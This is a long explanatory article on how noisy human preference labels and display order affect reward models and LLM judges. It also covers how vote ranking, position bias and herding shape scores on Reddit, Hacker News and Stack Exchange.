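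Wu considers the steady accuracy dangerous because developers who check only accuracy won't notice the damage. At a swap rate of 50%, the labels carried no information, but the correlation between the model's scores and answer length had risen from 0.16 to 0.39, so the model was rewarding longer answers.

Averaging also needs enough labels of the same kind. If only three labels in a dataset concern a rare disease, the other two can do little to offset a mistake in one of them, and the reward model must rely on what it learned from other medical questions. A forum has much the same problem when it ranks a post that few people have voted on.

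Labelling errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but 20% of labels come from people who always pick the longer one without reading. The shorter answer then gets 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the labels, so the order reverses. If 20% of the labels were instead flipped at random, the shorter answer would still get 56%. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people only makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. The Bradley-Terry model assumes there are no such labeller effects, an assumption that often fails in practice according to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). One person may also label thousands of pairs, so a personal habit can affect many prompts.

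The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs have them. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs closest in score, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal, but swapping the 30% with the widest differences left the signal largely intact. Software can introduce even more errors. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, affected so many ratings that correcting them changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

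In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) give another reason to care about label quality. They report results for reward models built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models and tested on hard chat comparisons, where guessing scores 50%. Models trained on Anthropic's 2022 data or two other public datasets scored at most 60%, while one trained on HelpSteer2, which they consider much cleaner, scored above 80%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so label noise may not explain the whole gap.

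### How often labellers agree

Labellers for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022 that preceded ChatGPT, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In Anthropic's data from the same year, researchers agreed with labellers on 63%. Two people choosing at random would agree on 50%.

Agreement is no higher in newer studies. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts compared finished pieces of work from their own occupations and agreed 71% of the time. They spent over an hour on each comparison on average, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of their disagreement. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed only 56% of the time.

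Agreement depends heavily on how different the answers are. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of replies in conversations about dementia care. The paper measures their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.52 overall but 0.78 on one of the easier sets of comparisons.

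Some preferences also seem to be weakly held. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset and explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many defended the answer they had rejected. Nobody swaps answers in ordinary labelling, so this doesn't show that recorded labels are wrong. But the participants' original choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time.

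### Three labels on one pair or one label on three pairs

A developer with money for 30,000 labels could put three on each of 10,000 pairs or one on each of 30,000. If every pair is equally hard and has a right answer, the agreement rate is enough to compare the two plans. Two people with individual accuracy a agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 73% implies an accuracy, a, of about 84%. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or about 93%.

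The first plan therefore gives about 9,300 correct majority labels and 700 wrong ones. The second gives about 25,200 correct labels and 4,800 wrong ones. By the same reasoning that gave the figure of 2.8 above, a label with error rate e is worth roughly (1 − 2e)² of a clean label. The first plan is then worth about 7,400 clean labels and the second about 13,800. The second plan also covers three times as many pairs, which helps the reward model generalise.

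Much of the first plan's loss comes from taking the majority. When all three labellers agree, they are right 99% of the time. But they will split two to one on about 40% of pairs, and then the majority is right only 84% of the time, no better than a single labeller. Training a reward model on all three labels would keep the information about the split. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems nevertheless discard it by reducing their labels to majority votes. Taking the majority also brings back the original problem, because a pair with three labels for A and one for B, whose best-fitting difference was 1.10, becomes a pair with one unopposed label.

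The assumption that all pairs are equally difficult is unrealistic. Suppose instead that everyone labels the same 46% of pairs correctly and guesses at random on the rest. Two labellers would still agree 73% of the time, but each would be 73% accurate. A majority vote of three would also be 73% accurate, because combining random guesses doesn't make them more accurate.

Collecting several labels per pair can show which pairs annotators disagree on. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, each recording which response was better on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". They kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart and the 22% where the average was a tie. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.49 to 0.88.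 Much of that rise was automatic, since they had removed the labels that disagreed. The filter also removes pairs on which thoughtful people differ, so a reward model trained on the remaining 7,118 pairs has little chance to learn about them.

Another way to get more from each label is to show people answers that differ more. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats a labeller's accuracy as the logistic function of the quality gap between two answers. In its worked examples, average accuracy rises from 73% to 78% and then 84% as the answers become more varied. However, a dataset made up only of easy pairs would teach the reward model less about fine distinctions.

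### When elaborate averaging pays off

A developer who collects several labels on each item can combine them in better ways than a majority vote. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) studied when these methods are worth the extra effort. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict those of the other 19.

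The simple method was a weighted average of the observed answers and the typical answers to all questions, which is a form of pseudo-votes. The elaborate one was a small neural network that saw each person's score separately. Its advantage depended on the scale:

| Scale | People the network needed, compared with simple averaging |
|---|---|
| Two points | about 17 instead of 18 |
| Five points | 44% fewer |
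| Eleven points | 54% fewer |

The difference arises because averaging estimates the share of people who would answer 3 or less using only whether each person answered 3 or less. The network can also learn that a particular person is always harsh and treat that person's low scores as weaker evidence. When only two answers are possible, the network has little of this extra detail to use.

When Kagrecha and colleagues used measures of error closer to the loss functions developers use for reward models, the savings fell to 29% for five points and 36% for eleven. The network also needs extra ratings to learn from. In their example with 10,000 questions, the total falls from 200,000 ratings to 160,000, a saving of 20%.

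They did not train a reward model, but assume that combining labels better would produce a better one. Every worker in their study answered every question, whereas labellers usually see only a small share of the pairs. Still, the results count against collecting detailed judgements and then reducing them to A or B, as Anthropic's researchers did with their eight-point scale. Wang and colleagues kept the detail in a simple way, multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. Their reward model scored 92.7 on a standard test, against 91.5 without the weights. WorldPM's developers tested whether the vote margin between two forum answers can serve a similar purpose.

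### Cautious estimates of reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply the idea behind the Wilson bound to rewards. Their method finds all the reward functions that are reasonably consistent with the labels and judges each policy by the one that rates it lowest. When each answer has its own score, this amounts to

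cautious reward = fitted reward − λ / √n

where n is the total number of comparisons and λ is larger for answers that appear in few of them.

They proved that caution can be necessary. In one problem with four possible answers, a policy trained on the ordinary fit falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, regardless of the number of labels. The cautious policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1 / √n, where n is the number of labels. The proof assumes that the labels cover the best answer reasonably well and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with bounded weights.

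The cautious estimate can fail when those assumptions don't hold. In their 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues tested it on one random sample of 60 simulated comparisons, with no bound on the scores. It overfitted just as the ordinary fit did, because subtracting a finite margin from an infinite score still leaves an infinite score. They also consider the method impractical for neural networks, whose margins of uncertainty take a lot of computation. RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is a crude substitute, because it keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers that labellers have seen, whether or not the reward model is accurate beyond them.

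Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the reward model itself to score cautiously instead. Their method samples several answers to a prompt and picks the one the reward model scores highest. It then trains the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer, while still predicting the human labels. The need to predict the labels protects the scores of answers that labellers clearly favoured, but not scores that are high because of a gap in the data.

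They tested the method on summaries of online posts. The highest-scoring summary from several samples beat the human-written one 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% of the time with the cautious one. They could also train a policy without the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point, and it performed well despite moving far. However, too much caution leads training to reject good but unusual answers.

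A developer can estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, training several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points and comparing their scores. Suppose five models score one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another 4.0, 3.5, 0.5, 3.0 and −0.5. The second has the higher average, at 2.1 against 2.0, but a developer who uses the lowest score will prefer the first. Because only differences between a model's scores have meaning, the developer must measure each model's scores relative to a common reference answer before comparing models.

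Disagreement between the models in an ensemble can show where labels are scarce, but it won't show a bias that the labels share. If labellers favoured long answers everywhere, all five models would agree in giving long answers higher scores.

A Bayesian reward model starts from a prior and gives each reward a range of plausible values instead of a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats rewards as distributions, and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which the difference between two scores has the same spread for every pair. A model without that restriction can represent some comparisons as more uncertain than others. A wide spread could mean that many people have judged such answers and disagree, or that few have judged them, and more labels would narrow it only in the second case.

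Developers who can still buy labels may prefer to reduce the uncertainty rather than allow for it. In their 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people to compare the answers whose difference the existing labels cover least. This resembles showing readers a comment with few votes, except that the developer pays for the judgement and can be sure of getting it.

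## How display order changes votes and labels

A developer can send a labeller any pair of answers that needs judging, but a forum has to place each post on a page and wait for votes. The post's position affects those votes in two ways. Readers may never see a post far down the page, and they may favour certain positions among the posts they do see. A labeller sees both answers in a pair, so position can bias preference labels mainly in the second way.

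### Reddit's "hot" score and its misplaced sign

Written as a formula with the post's age in it, the "hot" score seems to need constant updating. Reddit's code produces the same order without calculating ages at all:

hot score = s × log₁₀(max(|U − D|, 1)) + t / 45,000

U and D are the upvotes and downvotes, and s is 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether net votes are positive, zero or negative. t is the number of seconds from a fixed moment in December 2005 to the post's submission. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post submitted 12.5 hours after another starts one point ahead, which is equivalent to having ten times the net votes. Miller explained that the formula leaves out the current time because it is the same for every post and so can't change their order. Newer posts start with more points, and older posts don't lose points as they age.

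Miller also showed what the time term could represent. If readers return at random moments, the probability that a reader has not visited since a post appeared falls exponentially with the post's age. The logarithm of that probability falls linearly, as Reddit's time term does, and Reddit's constant matches an average of 5.43 hours between visits. On this reading, the discount for age roughly adjusts for exposure, because most readers have already had a chance to see an old post.

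Reddit adjusted the score for its front page, which mixed posts from many subreddits. According to mitodl's *Sorting*, developers' notes on the code, the adjustment kept busy communities from crowding out quieter ones.

Reddit's public code had an error in it for at least nineteen months. The sign s multiplied the time term instead of the votes:

hot score = log₁₀(max(|U − D|, 1)) + s × t / 45,000

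This made no difference to posts with positive net votes, but for those with negative net votes it turned the time term from a bonus of several thousand points into a penalty of the same size. Business Insider's *Two Programmers Claim Reddit's Voting Algorithm Is Flawed* (2013) reported that Jonathan Rochkind and Ian Greenleaf, both programmers, had found the error separately.

Greenleaf compared a year-old post with two upvotes to a new one with two downvotes. In December 2013 the old post would have scored about 4,910. The new one should have scored 5,610 and ranked far above it, since two net downvotes should lower a post's score only as much as 3.8 extra hours of age. Because the sign was in the wrong place, it scored −5,610. Even one early downvote could push a new post far down the ranking, because it cancelled the automatic upvote that every post starts with, leaving s at zero and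 removing the whole time term.

The error also put unpopular posts in the wrong order. Greenleaf saw that they appeared oldest first, and the same formula would rank a post with 100 net downvotes above one of the same age with two.

Rochkind had told Reddit about the problem in May 2012. Alfonso reported in *Is this voting quirk Reddit's worst flaw or its greatest strength?* that both programmers were told the code worked this way "by design". Business Insider quoted a fuller defence from a Hacker News commenter who appeared to be a Reddit administrator. The commenter argued that posts with negative scores would not reach the "hot" page anyway, and that readers could still find them on the "new" page, which ignores votes.

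That answer is fair for a busy subreddit, where many posts with positive scores compete for the front page, but less convincing for a quiet one. Greenleaf had watched a downvoted new post disappear from a first page that still contained month-old submissions. The error also let the first one or two voters remove a post from "hot". Alfonso mentions an allegation that a founder of the meme site Quickmeme used bots to do this to competitors' posts.

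By July 2015, when Miller wrote out the formula with "a recent change", the sign applied to the votes. Lobsters, a link-sharing forum for programmers, uses a similar formula that also applies the sign to the votes. According to Raykar (2026), each story there also gets a starting score that depends on its topic tag and who submitted it.

Hacker News discounts age differently from Reddit. On Reddit, a post always needs about 6.3 times as many net votes to make up for ten more hours of age. On Hacker News, a story needs about 56 times as many upvotes to keep its score through its first ten hours, but only about twice as many between its 24th hour and its 34th. New stories therefore have little time to attract votes before they fall in the ranking. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) analyzed the top 60 stories over several days and found the published formula mostly accurate. It also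 found penalties on 20% of front-page stories, including any with "NSA" in the title, so the unpublished adjustments may matter more than Stoddard thought.

### What a place on the page is worth

Stoddard picked out Hacker News stories that had exactly 3 upvotes when they entered the main ranking, within half an hour of submission. Their scores were nearly identical, so whether one began on the first page or a later one depended mostly on which other stories were in the ranking at the time. Stories that began on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. Few readers look past the first page, so stories that began on later pages had little chance to gain votes.

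To estimate how exposure falls with rank, Stoddard recorded positions and votes on Hacker News and several subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. The basic model was

expected votes in ten minutes = exp(position effect + article quality)

A full version of the model added terms for the article's age and visible score. The model can separate an article's quality from the effect of its position because the same article appears in many positions and different articles appear in the same position. Quality here means the votes an article would get if every article had the same number of viewers and nobody could see the scores.

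The view rate, which Stoddard estimated from votes rather than from counts of views, fell roughly exponentially over the first 90 positions. On Hacker News it also dropped sharply between positions 30 and 31, where the first page ends, while the subreddits showed a smoother decline. For two subreddits, the full model implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50. Position and score are so closely correlated that the model could not always separate their effects, so Stoddard removed the visible score from the model for those two subreddits.

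Even so, the better articles mostly got higher scores. The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the subreddits, and few mediocre articles became very popular. But these results cover only articles with enough votes to analyse. Of the roughly 5,000 stories posted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The sites seem to rank the stories that get attention fairly well, but to be much worse at selecting which stories get attention.

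Reddit users partly make up for this by posting the same thing again. Stoddard looked at YouTube videos that became popular in r/videos in 2012. Of those with over a million YouTube views, only 59% had succeeded on their first submission. The others needed at least one more submission, which gave them another chance at early exposure.

Ranking by popularity can also favour kinds of items that are few in number. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) models readers who choose between two classes of items, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sources, and who click more on higher-ranked items. Suppose there are 2 left-leaning sources and 18 right-leaning ones, and 40% of readers prefer each side. Before ranking affects clicks, each left-leaning source gets 20% of all clicks from readers who prefer the left, while each right-leaning source gets about 2% from readers who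 prefer the right. The two left-leaning sources rise to the top and then also get clicks from readers who have no preference. In the model, a class can attract more total clicks when it has fewer members. A high vote count may therefore reflect a lack of similar competitors.

### Choosing among answers on the same page

Stack Exchange sorts answers by net votes. Until August 2009 it listed tied answers oldest first, and then it switched to ordering them at random. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018) uses this switch to measure the effect of position. Tied answers show the same score, so the vote count cannot explain why readers pick one over the other.

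One study compared 200,000 votes cast before Stack Overflow changed how it ordered tied answers with 2.8 million cast afterward. The older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get a vote when it always came first than when the order was random. On pages with 15 answers, it got about 45% of the pair's votes when it always came first and about 35% under random order. Random order puts it first half the time, so it must have got about 25% when it came second, which means that moving up one place nearly doubled its share.

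The advantage of coming first grew with the number of answers on the page. Burghardt and colleagues note that Oktay, Taylor and Jensen studied the same switch in 2010 and found no significant effect, apparently because they pooled all the pages.

Burghardt and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the order of the answers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, chose the best answer to each of ten questions about English usage taken from Stack Exchange. They saw either two or eight answers, in random order. When no scores were shown, workers who saw eight answers favoured the ones near the top, but workers who saw two chose the second more often than the first, a result the researchers could not explain.

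Other workers saw invented scores beside the answers, with the highest at the top. They chose from the top half of the list 58% of the time with two answers and 68% with eight. Visible scores add herding to the effect of position. But the pattern for two answers almost exactly matched the one Burghardt and colleagues found in 790,000 real votes on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites, where the top answer had earned its position. Much of the top answer's lead on short pages may therefore come from its position. On pages with eight answers, real voters favoured the top answer more strongly than the workers did, so its quality probably also influenced their votes.

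Without an experiment, researchers have to use statistics to separate the effect of position from other influences on votes, and ordinary regression does this badly. A good answer attracts early votes, those votes move it up, and later readers may vote for it because it is good, popular or near the top. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects an answer's early votes and position and influences its later votes only through them. The instrument is how early an answer was posted relative to competing answers.

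The method first uses a regression to predict each answer's initial votes and position from its timing, then uses those predictions in a second regression to explain later votes. If timing is unrelated to quality, as the method assumes, this should remove the influence of quality differences from the estimates. Compared with this method, ordinary regression understated the effect of position by up to 1.9 times and overstated the effect of initial votes by 1.8 to 2.3 times.

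The assumption is questionable because experts may write better answers and also write them faster. Dev and colleagues adjusted for the writer's reputation, which only partly addresses this problem. Still, their result is consistent with the Mechanical Turk experiment, where scores made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for position.

### Dividing by exposure and randomising the order

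One remedy is to count upvotes per viewer. Suppose one post has 80 upvotes and another has 30, but 800 people saw the first and 200 saw the second. Then 10% of the first post's viewers upvoted it, compared with 15% for the second. At that rate, the second would get 120 upvotes from 800 viewers.

Rates from small samples are still less reliable. Using the number of viewers rather than votes as the sample size, the Wilson lower bound is 0.08 for the first post and 0.11 for the second, so the second ranks higher. If the second had received 3 upvotes from 20 viewers, its rate would still be 15%, but its lower bound would be 0.05, and it would rank below the first until more people had seen it.

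A site can record how often it sent out a page but not how far down each reader looked. It can use view rates like Stoddard's to estimate how many readers saw each post. If 100 page loads put a post where everybody looks and another 1,000 put it where one reader in ten looks, its estimated exposure is 100 + 100, or 200 viewers. Errors in the view rates directly affect the ranking, and they matter most near the bottom of the page, where the rates are small.

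Miller, in *Ranking News Items With Upvotes*, proposed a version that needs only a story's upvotes and age:

score = U × exp(−λt) / (1 − exp(−λt))

Here t is the story's age and λ is the rate at which readers return to the site. The denominator is the share of users who have visited since the story appeared, so dividing by it estimates the upvotes the story would have if every user had visited. The factor exp(−λt) is the chance that the next reader hasn't seen the story. The total number of users drops out because it is the same for every story.

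If readers return every 5.43 hours on average, about 17% of them have visited after one hour. A story with 20 upvotes by then is projected to reach 119. A story with 60 upvotes after 5.43 hours, when 63% have visited, is projected to reach 95. Multiplying each projected total by the share of readers who have not yet visited gives scores of 99 and 35. The calculation assumes that every visitor sees every story, which Stoddard's figures for the second and third pages of Hacker News contradict.

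Dividing votes by exposure corrects only for whether people saw an item. If readers look at two answers and prefer the upper one because of its position, both answers have the same number of viewers, so the division doesn't remove the bias. Random order addresses both problems because each answer spends about the same time in each position.

Burghardt and colleagues suggest showing new answers in random order, without scores, and sorting them only once their quality is clear. In their experiment without scores, an answer's popularity averaged over positions was fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between screens that showed two answers and screens that showed eight. Early readers would get an unsorted page, which is a serious drawback for a site that depends on showing good answers at the top, but not for a company that pays people to compare answers.

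### Two answers on a labelling screen

When people are assigned a pair of answers to compare, they are shown both, so most differences in exposure disappear, such as one answer starting on the second page. These differences return when developers train on feedback that people volunteer, or on forum votes, where older comments have had more time to collect votes. A Stanford dataset made from Reddit comments therefore filters its pairs by posting time.

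Display order may also affect how labellers choose between responses. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with the rest averaging out to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggested that labellers may have favoured the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

The same labellers also rated each response separately for helpfulness. The second response scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. This gap could arise because the second responses were better or because labellers tended to rate the second response more generously, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

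Assigning positions at random removes the ambiguity, since neither position then gets better answers on average. In a dataset with randomised positions, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, though an even split could also occur if some people favoured the first response and others the second. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation across many languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the order reversed, and human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. These results and the modest gap in HelpSteer2-Preference suggest that order has little effect on people comparing two answers, though it did affect the Mechanical Turk workers.

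A small bias can still do harm if position correlates with something in the text. The reward model scores one answer at a time, without information about its position on the screen, so it can't learn to favour second place itself. But if a developer always shows the old model's answer first and the new model's second, any preference raters have for the second answer becomes extra reward for the new model's writing style.

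The Bradley-Terry model can include the effect as an extra term, b:

P(second answer wins) = σ(r(second) − r(first) + b)

Suppose labellers pick the second of two equally good answers 60% of the time, so b is ln(60/40), or 0.41. Suppose also that 55% of them would prefer answer A to answer B without this bias. If A always comes first, only 45% choose it, and the reward model learns the wrong order. If A comes first in half of the comparisons, 45% choose it when it is first and 65% when it is second, for an average of 55%.

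Randomising the order of answers leaves individual labels as unreliable as before, but the errors no longer favour one kind of answer, so they largely cancel out across a dataset, much like random flips. A developer who records the positions can also estimate b from the labels and drop it when scoring answers. Order effects are usually harder to correct on forums, because readers expect the best items at the top and an item's early position affects everything that happens to it afterwards. In labelling, one person's choice doesn't affect the order the next labeller sees.

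Some developers ask labellers to rank several answers at once, which is closer to a forum page. The nearest comparison is the Mechanical Turk experiment, where workers picked the best of eight answers on a screen and favoured the top position. Ranking all eight would make them consider the lower answers too, which may weaken the bias, but they could also tire before the end of the list. In either case, shuffling the list separately for each labeller would stop position from consistently favouring the same answers.

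### Model judges and the order of the prompt

Developers increasingly use language models to compare answers, and these models are much more sensitive to order than people are. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. When the order was reversed, the largest model switched to the other summary in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%.

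Response order still affects newer models' judgments. The three models in *Automated Concept Discovery* all favoured the second response on the data where people split evenly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, showing them each of 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, the share of pairs on which reversing the order changed their choice ranged from 24% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

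Those comparisons were hard because holding every summary to a tenth of its article's length left the summaries in each pair very similar. Zarei and colleagues had set this length because the judges otherwise tended to choose the longer summary. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that the bias is strongest when answers are close in quality.

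However, the pairs with flipped verdicts were hardly more alike than the others. Their average similarity was 0.876, against 0.868 for the others, on a scale where 1 means the closest match. This doesn't contradict the survey, because similar wording doesn't guarantee similar quality. But it means a developer can't find the unreliable verdicts by looking for pairs that read alike.

The position a judge favours depends on the layout of the prompt. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a paper on training with AI feedback, found that its model labeller favoured the answer shown second. The labeller's agreement with humans was 63.0% when the answer they had chosen came first and 69.3% when it came second. *Direct Advantage Regression* notes that the second answer is closer to the instructions at the end of the prompt.

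Zarei and colleagues varied the layout and found a different pattern. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned towards the second summary when the article came after the summaries, and overwhelmingly towards the first when the article came before them. A preference for the summary nearer the end of the prompt can't explain that reversal. A bias measured with one template may therefore shrink or change direction in another, so developers would have to measure it again each time they rewrite the prompt.

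The simplest check is to compare each pair in both orders, which costs far less with a model than with people. When the two verdicts disagree, the developer can drop the pair or give it a soft label of 50%. Verdicts that stay the same in both orders rarely contradict one another. Zarei and colleagues looked for circles, in which a judge preferred one summary to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Among sets of three summaries where every verdict stayed the same after the swap, at most 1.7% formed a circle. But in the worst cases fewer than a fifth of the sets met that condition, so a developer who keeps only consistent verdicts may throw away most of the data.

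Letting a model judge declare a tie reduces some of the disagreement caused by display order. Zarei and colleagues combined an "Equal" option with instructions to assess the summaries criterion by criterion, and disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% for every judge and layout. Part of the improvement comes from judges declining to choose, because two "Equal" verdicts count as agreement. Wang and colleagues gave human labellers no such option for HelpSteer2-Preference, hoping they would look harder for small differences. When a model judge must choose between nearly equal responses, its choice seems to depend mostly on the layout of the prompt.

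Developers can also reward the judge during training for reaching the right verdict and for giving the same verdict in both orders, as the survey describes. They can instead have the judge score each answer in a separate prompt, as in *Direct Advantage Regression*. This removes the effect of order, but the judge can no longer compare the two answers side by side.

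## What changes when voters can see the score

Visible totals can lead to herding, in which voters copy one another. It is hard to tell from ordinary voting records how much this happens, because good posts tend to have high totals anyway. Researchers have therefore cast votes at random and observed how people voted afterward.

### Votes cast at random

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, experimented on comments at a news-sharing site they could not name. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, between December 2010 and May 2011 the researchers gave 4,049 new comments an immediate upvote and 1,942 an immediate downvote, and left 95,290 alone. Users then cast 308,515 votes on these comments.

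The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments finished with scores 25% higher on average. The site ordered comments by time, not votes. The fake upvote changed the number beside a comment but didn't move it up the page, so more exposure can't explain the result.

Fake downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly. Taylor says in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who has run similar experiments, told MIT News that the difference between the effects of fake upvotes and fake downvotes would be easier to explain if the site's users tended to be positive about comments in general.

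A visible score could affect voting by attracting a different set of voters or by changing what voters think. The researchers observed the same users many times, so they could test both explanations. Both kinds of fake vote increased turnout, but Taylor reports little evidence that they drew in different types of people. The share of upvotes within groups of users did change, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions. The effect also varied by subject, with fake upvotes raising scores in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news.

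Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability. It cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted the program's vote. A second program did the same with the newest comment on the top post in Reddit's "rising" list.

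| Experiment | Items | Average final score after a fake upvote | After a fake downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 101,281 | 25% higher | no clear change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 93,019 | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | 96,486 | no clear change | 37% lower |

Glenski and Weninger's introduction gives the number of comments as 128,316, but their three groups add up to 96,486. The difference is 31,830, exactly the number of downvoted comments, so the larger figure probably counts those twice. The group sizes are a bigger worry, because with equal probabilities they should differ by a few hundred at most, but there were 35,704 upvoted comments and only 28,952 in the control group. Something other than chance must have caused this gap, so the comment results are less trustworthy than the post results.

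The averages also depend heavily on a few very popular items. At least half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reports that a fake upvote left the median unchanged. But it made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points, and a fake downvote made a comment 46.6% less likely to do so. Fake upvotes did not significantly raise the average score of comments, though the full distribution of scores did differ significantly from the control group's.

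### Why the two studies disagree

The 2015 paper called the reason for the disagreement over downvotes unclear, but the most likely explanation is that Reddit ranks by votes. A downvoted comment on Muchnik's site stayed where it was, so readers could still see the unfair score and correct it. On Reddit it moved down, and in a long discussion it could drop out of the 200 comments that the page displays by default, where fewer readers would see it and correct its score. Glenski and Weninger also attribute most of the gain for upvoted posts to greater visibility. Their experiment therefore measures herding and exposure together, and they could not separate the two afterwards because they did not record each comment's position on the page.

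The sites also differed socially. Muchnik's site let users mark each other as friends or enemies, and Watts credited friends with correcting many of the fake downvotes. Reddit users are mostly strangers to each other. Glenski and Weninger found that over 99.9% of comments were replies to someone the writer had never replied to before.

Downvoted posts lost only 5%, which is odd given that for much of the experiment Reddit's public code still contained the misplaced sign that let a single early downvote remove a new post from "hot". Perhaps readers of the "new" page soon gave another upvote to posts that were going to do well, restoring their place. That would fit Glenski and Weninger's other finding that a fake downvote did not make a post less likely to reach a very high score.

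### Running the same vote several times

To find out how far a whole ranking depends on luck, researchers need to start several separate groups with the same items and see whether they end up with the same favourites. An experiment with single votes can't show this.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided among eight "worlds" that developed separately, each starting with zero downloads. They also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

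The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who couldn't see download counts. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds with visible counts than in this group, and a song's share varied more between those worlds than between random halves of the group. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish at almost any rank.

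Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, each participant saw the songs in a grid in random order, so the download counts could influence people only through the numbers displayed. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. That increase combines the effect of the counts with the effect of position, and the change from a grid to a column may also have contributed.

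Hogg and Lerman (2015), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, tried to measure the two effects separately. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to recommend science stories from a list of 100. A control group saw the list in random order without vote counts, and from its votes they estimated two quantities for the formula

chance of a vote = appeal of the story × chance of looking at its position

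Other groups saw the counts, with the stories either in a fixed order or sorted by most recent recommendation. Each arrangement ran in two parallel worlds. Hogg and Lerman then compared the votes each story received with the number the formula predicted.

After this adjustment, stories with visible counts in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes as stories in the bottom quarter. The same ratio was 3 for appeal and 4 for position, so the visible count mattered roughly half as much as either. The estimate for the highest counts is uncertain because stories had counts in the top quarter in only 165 of about 81,300 showings.

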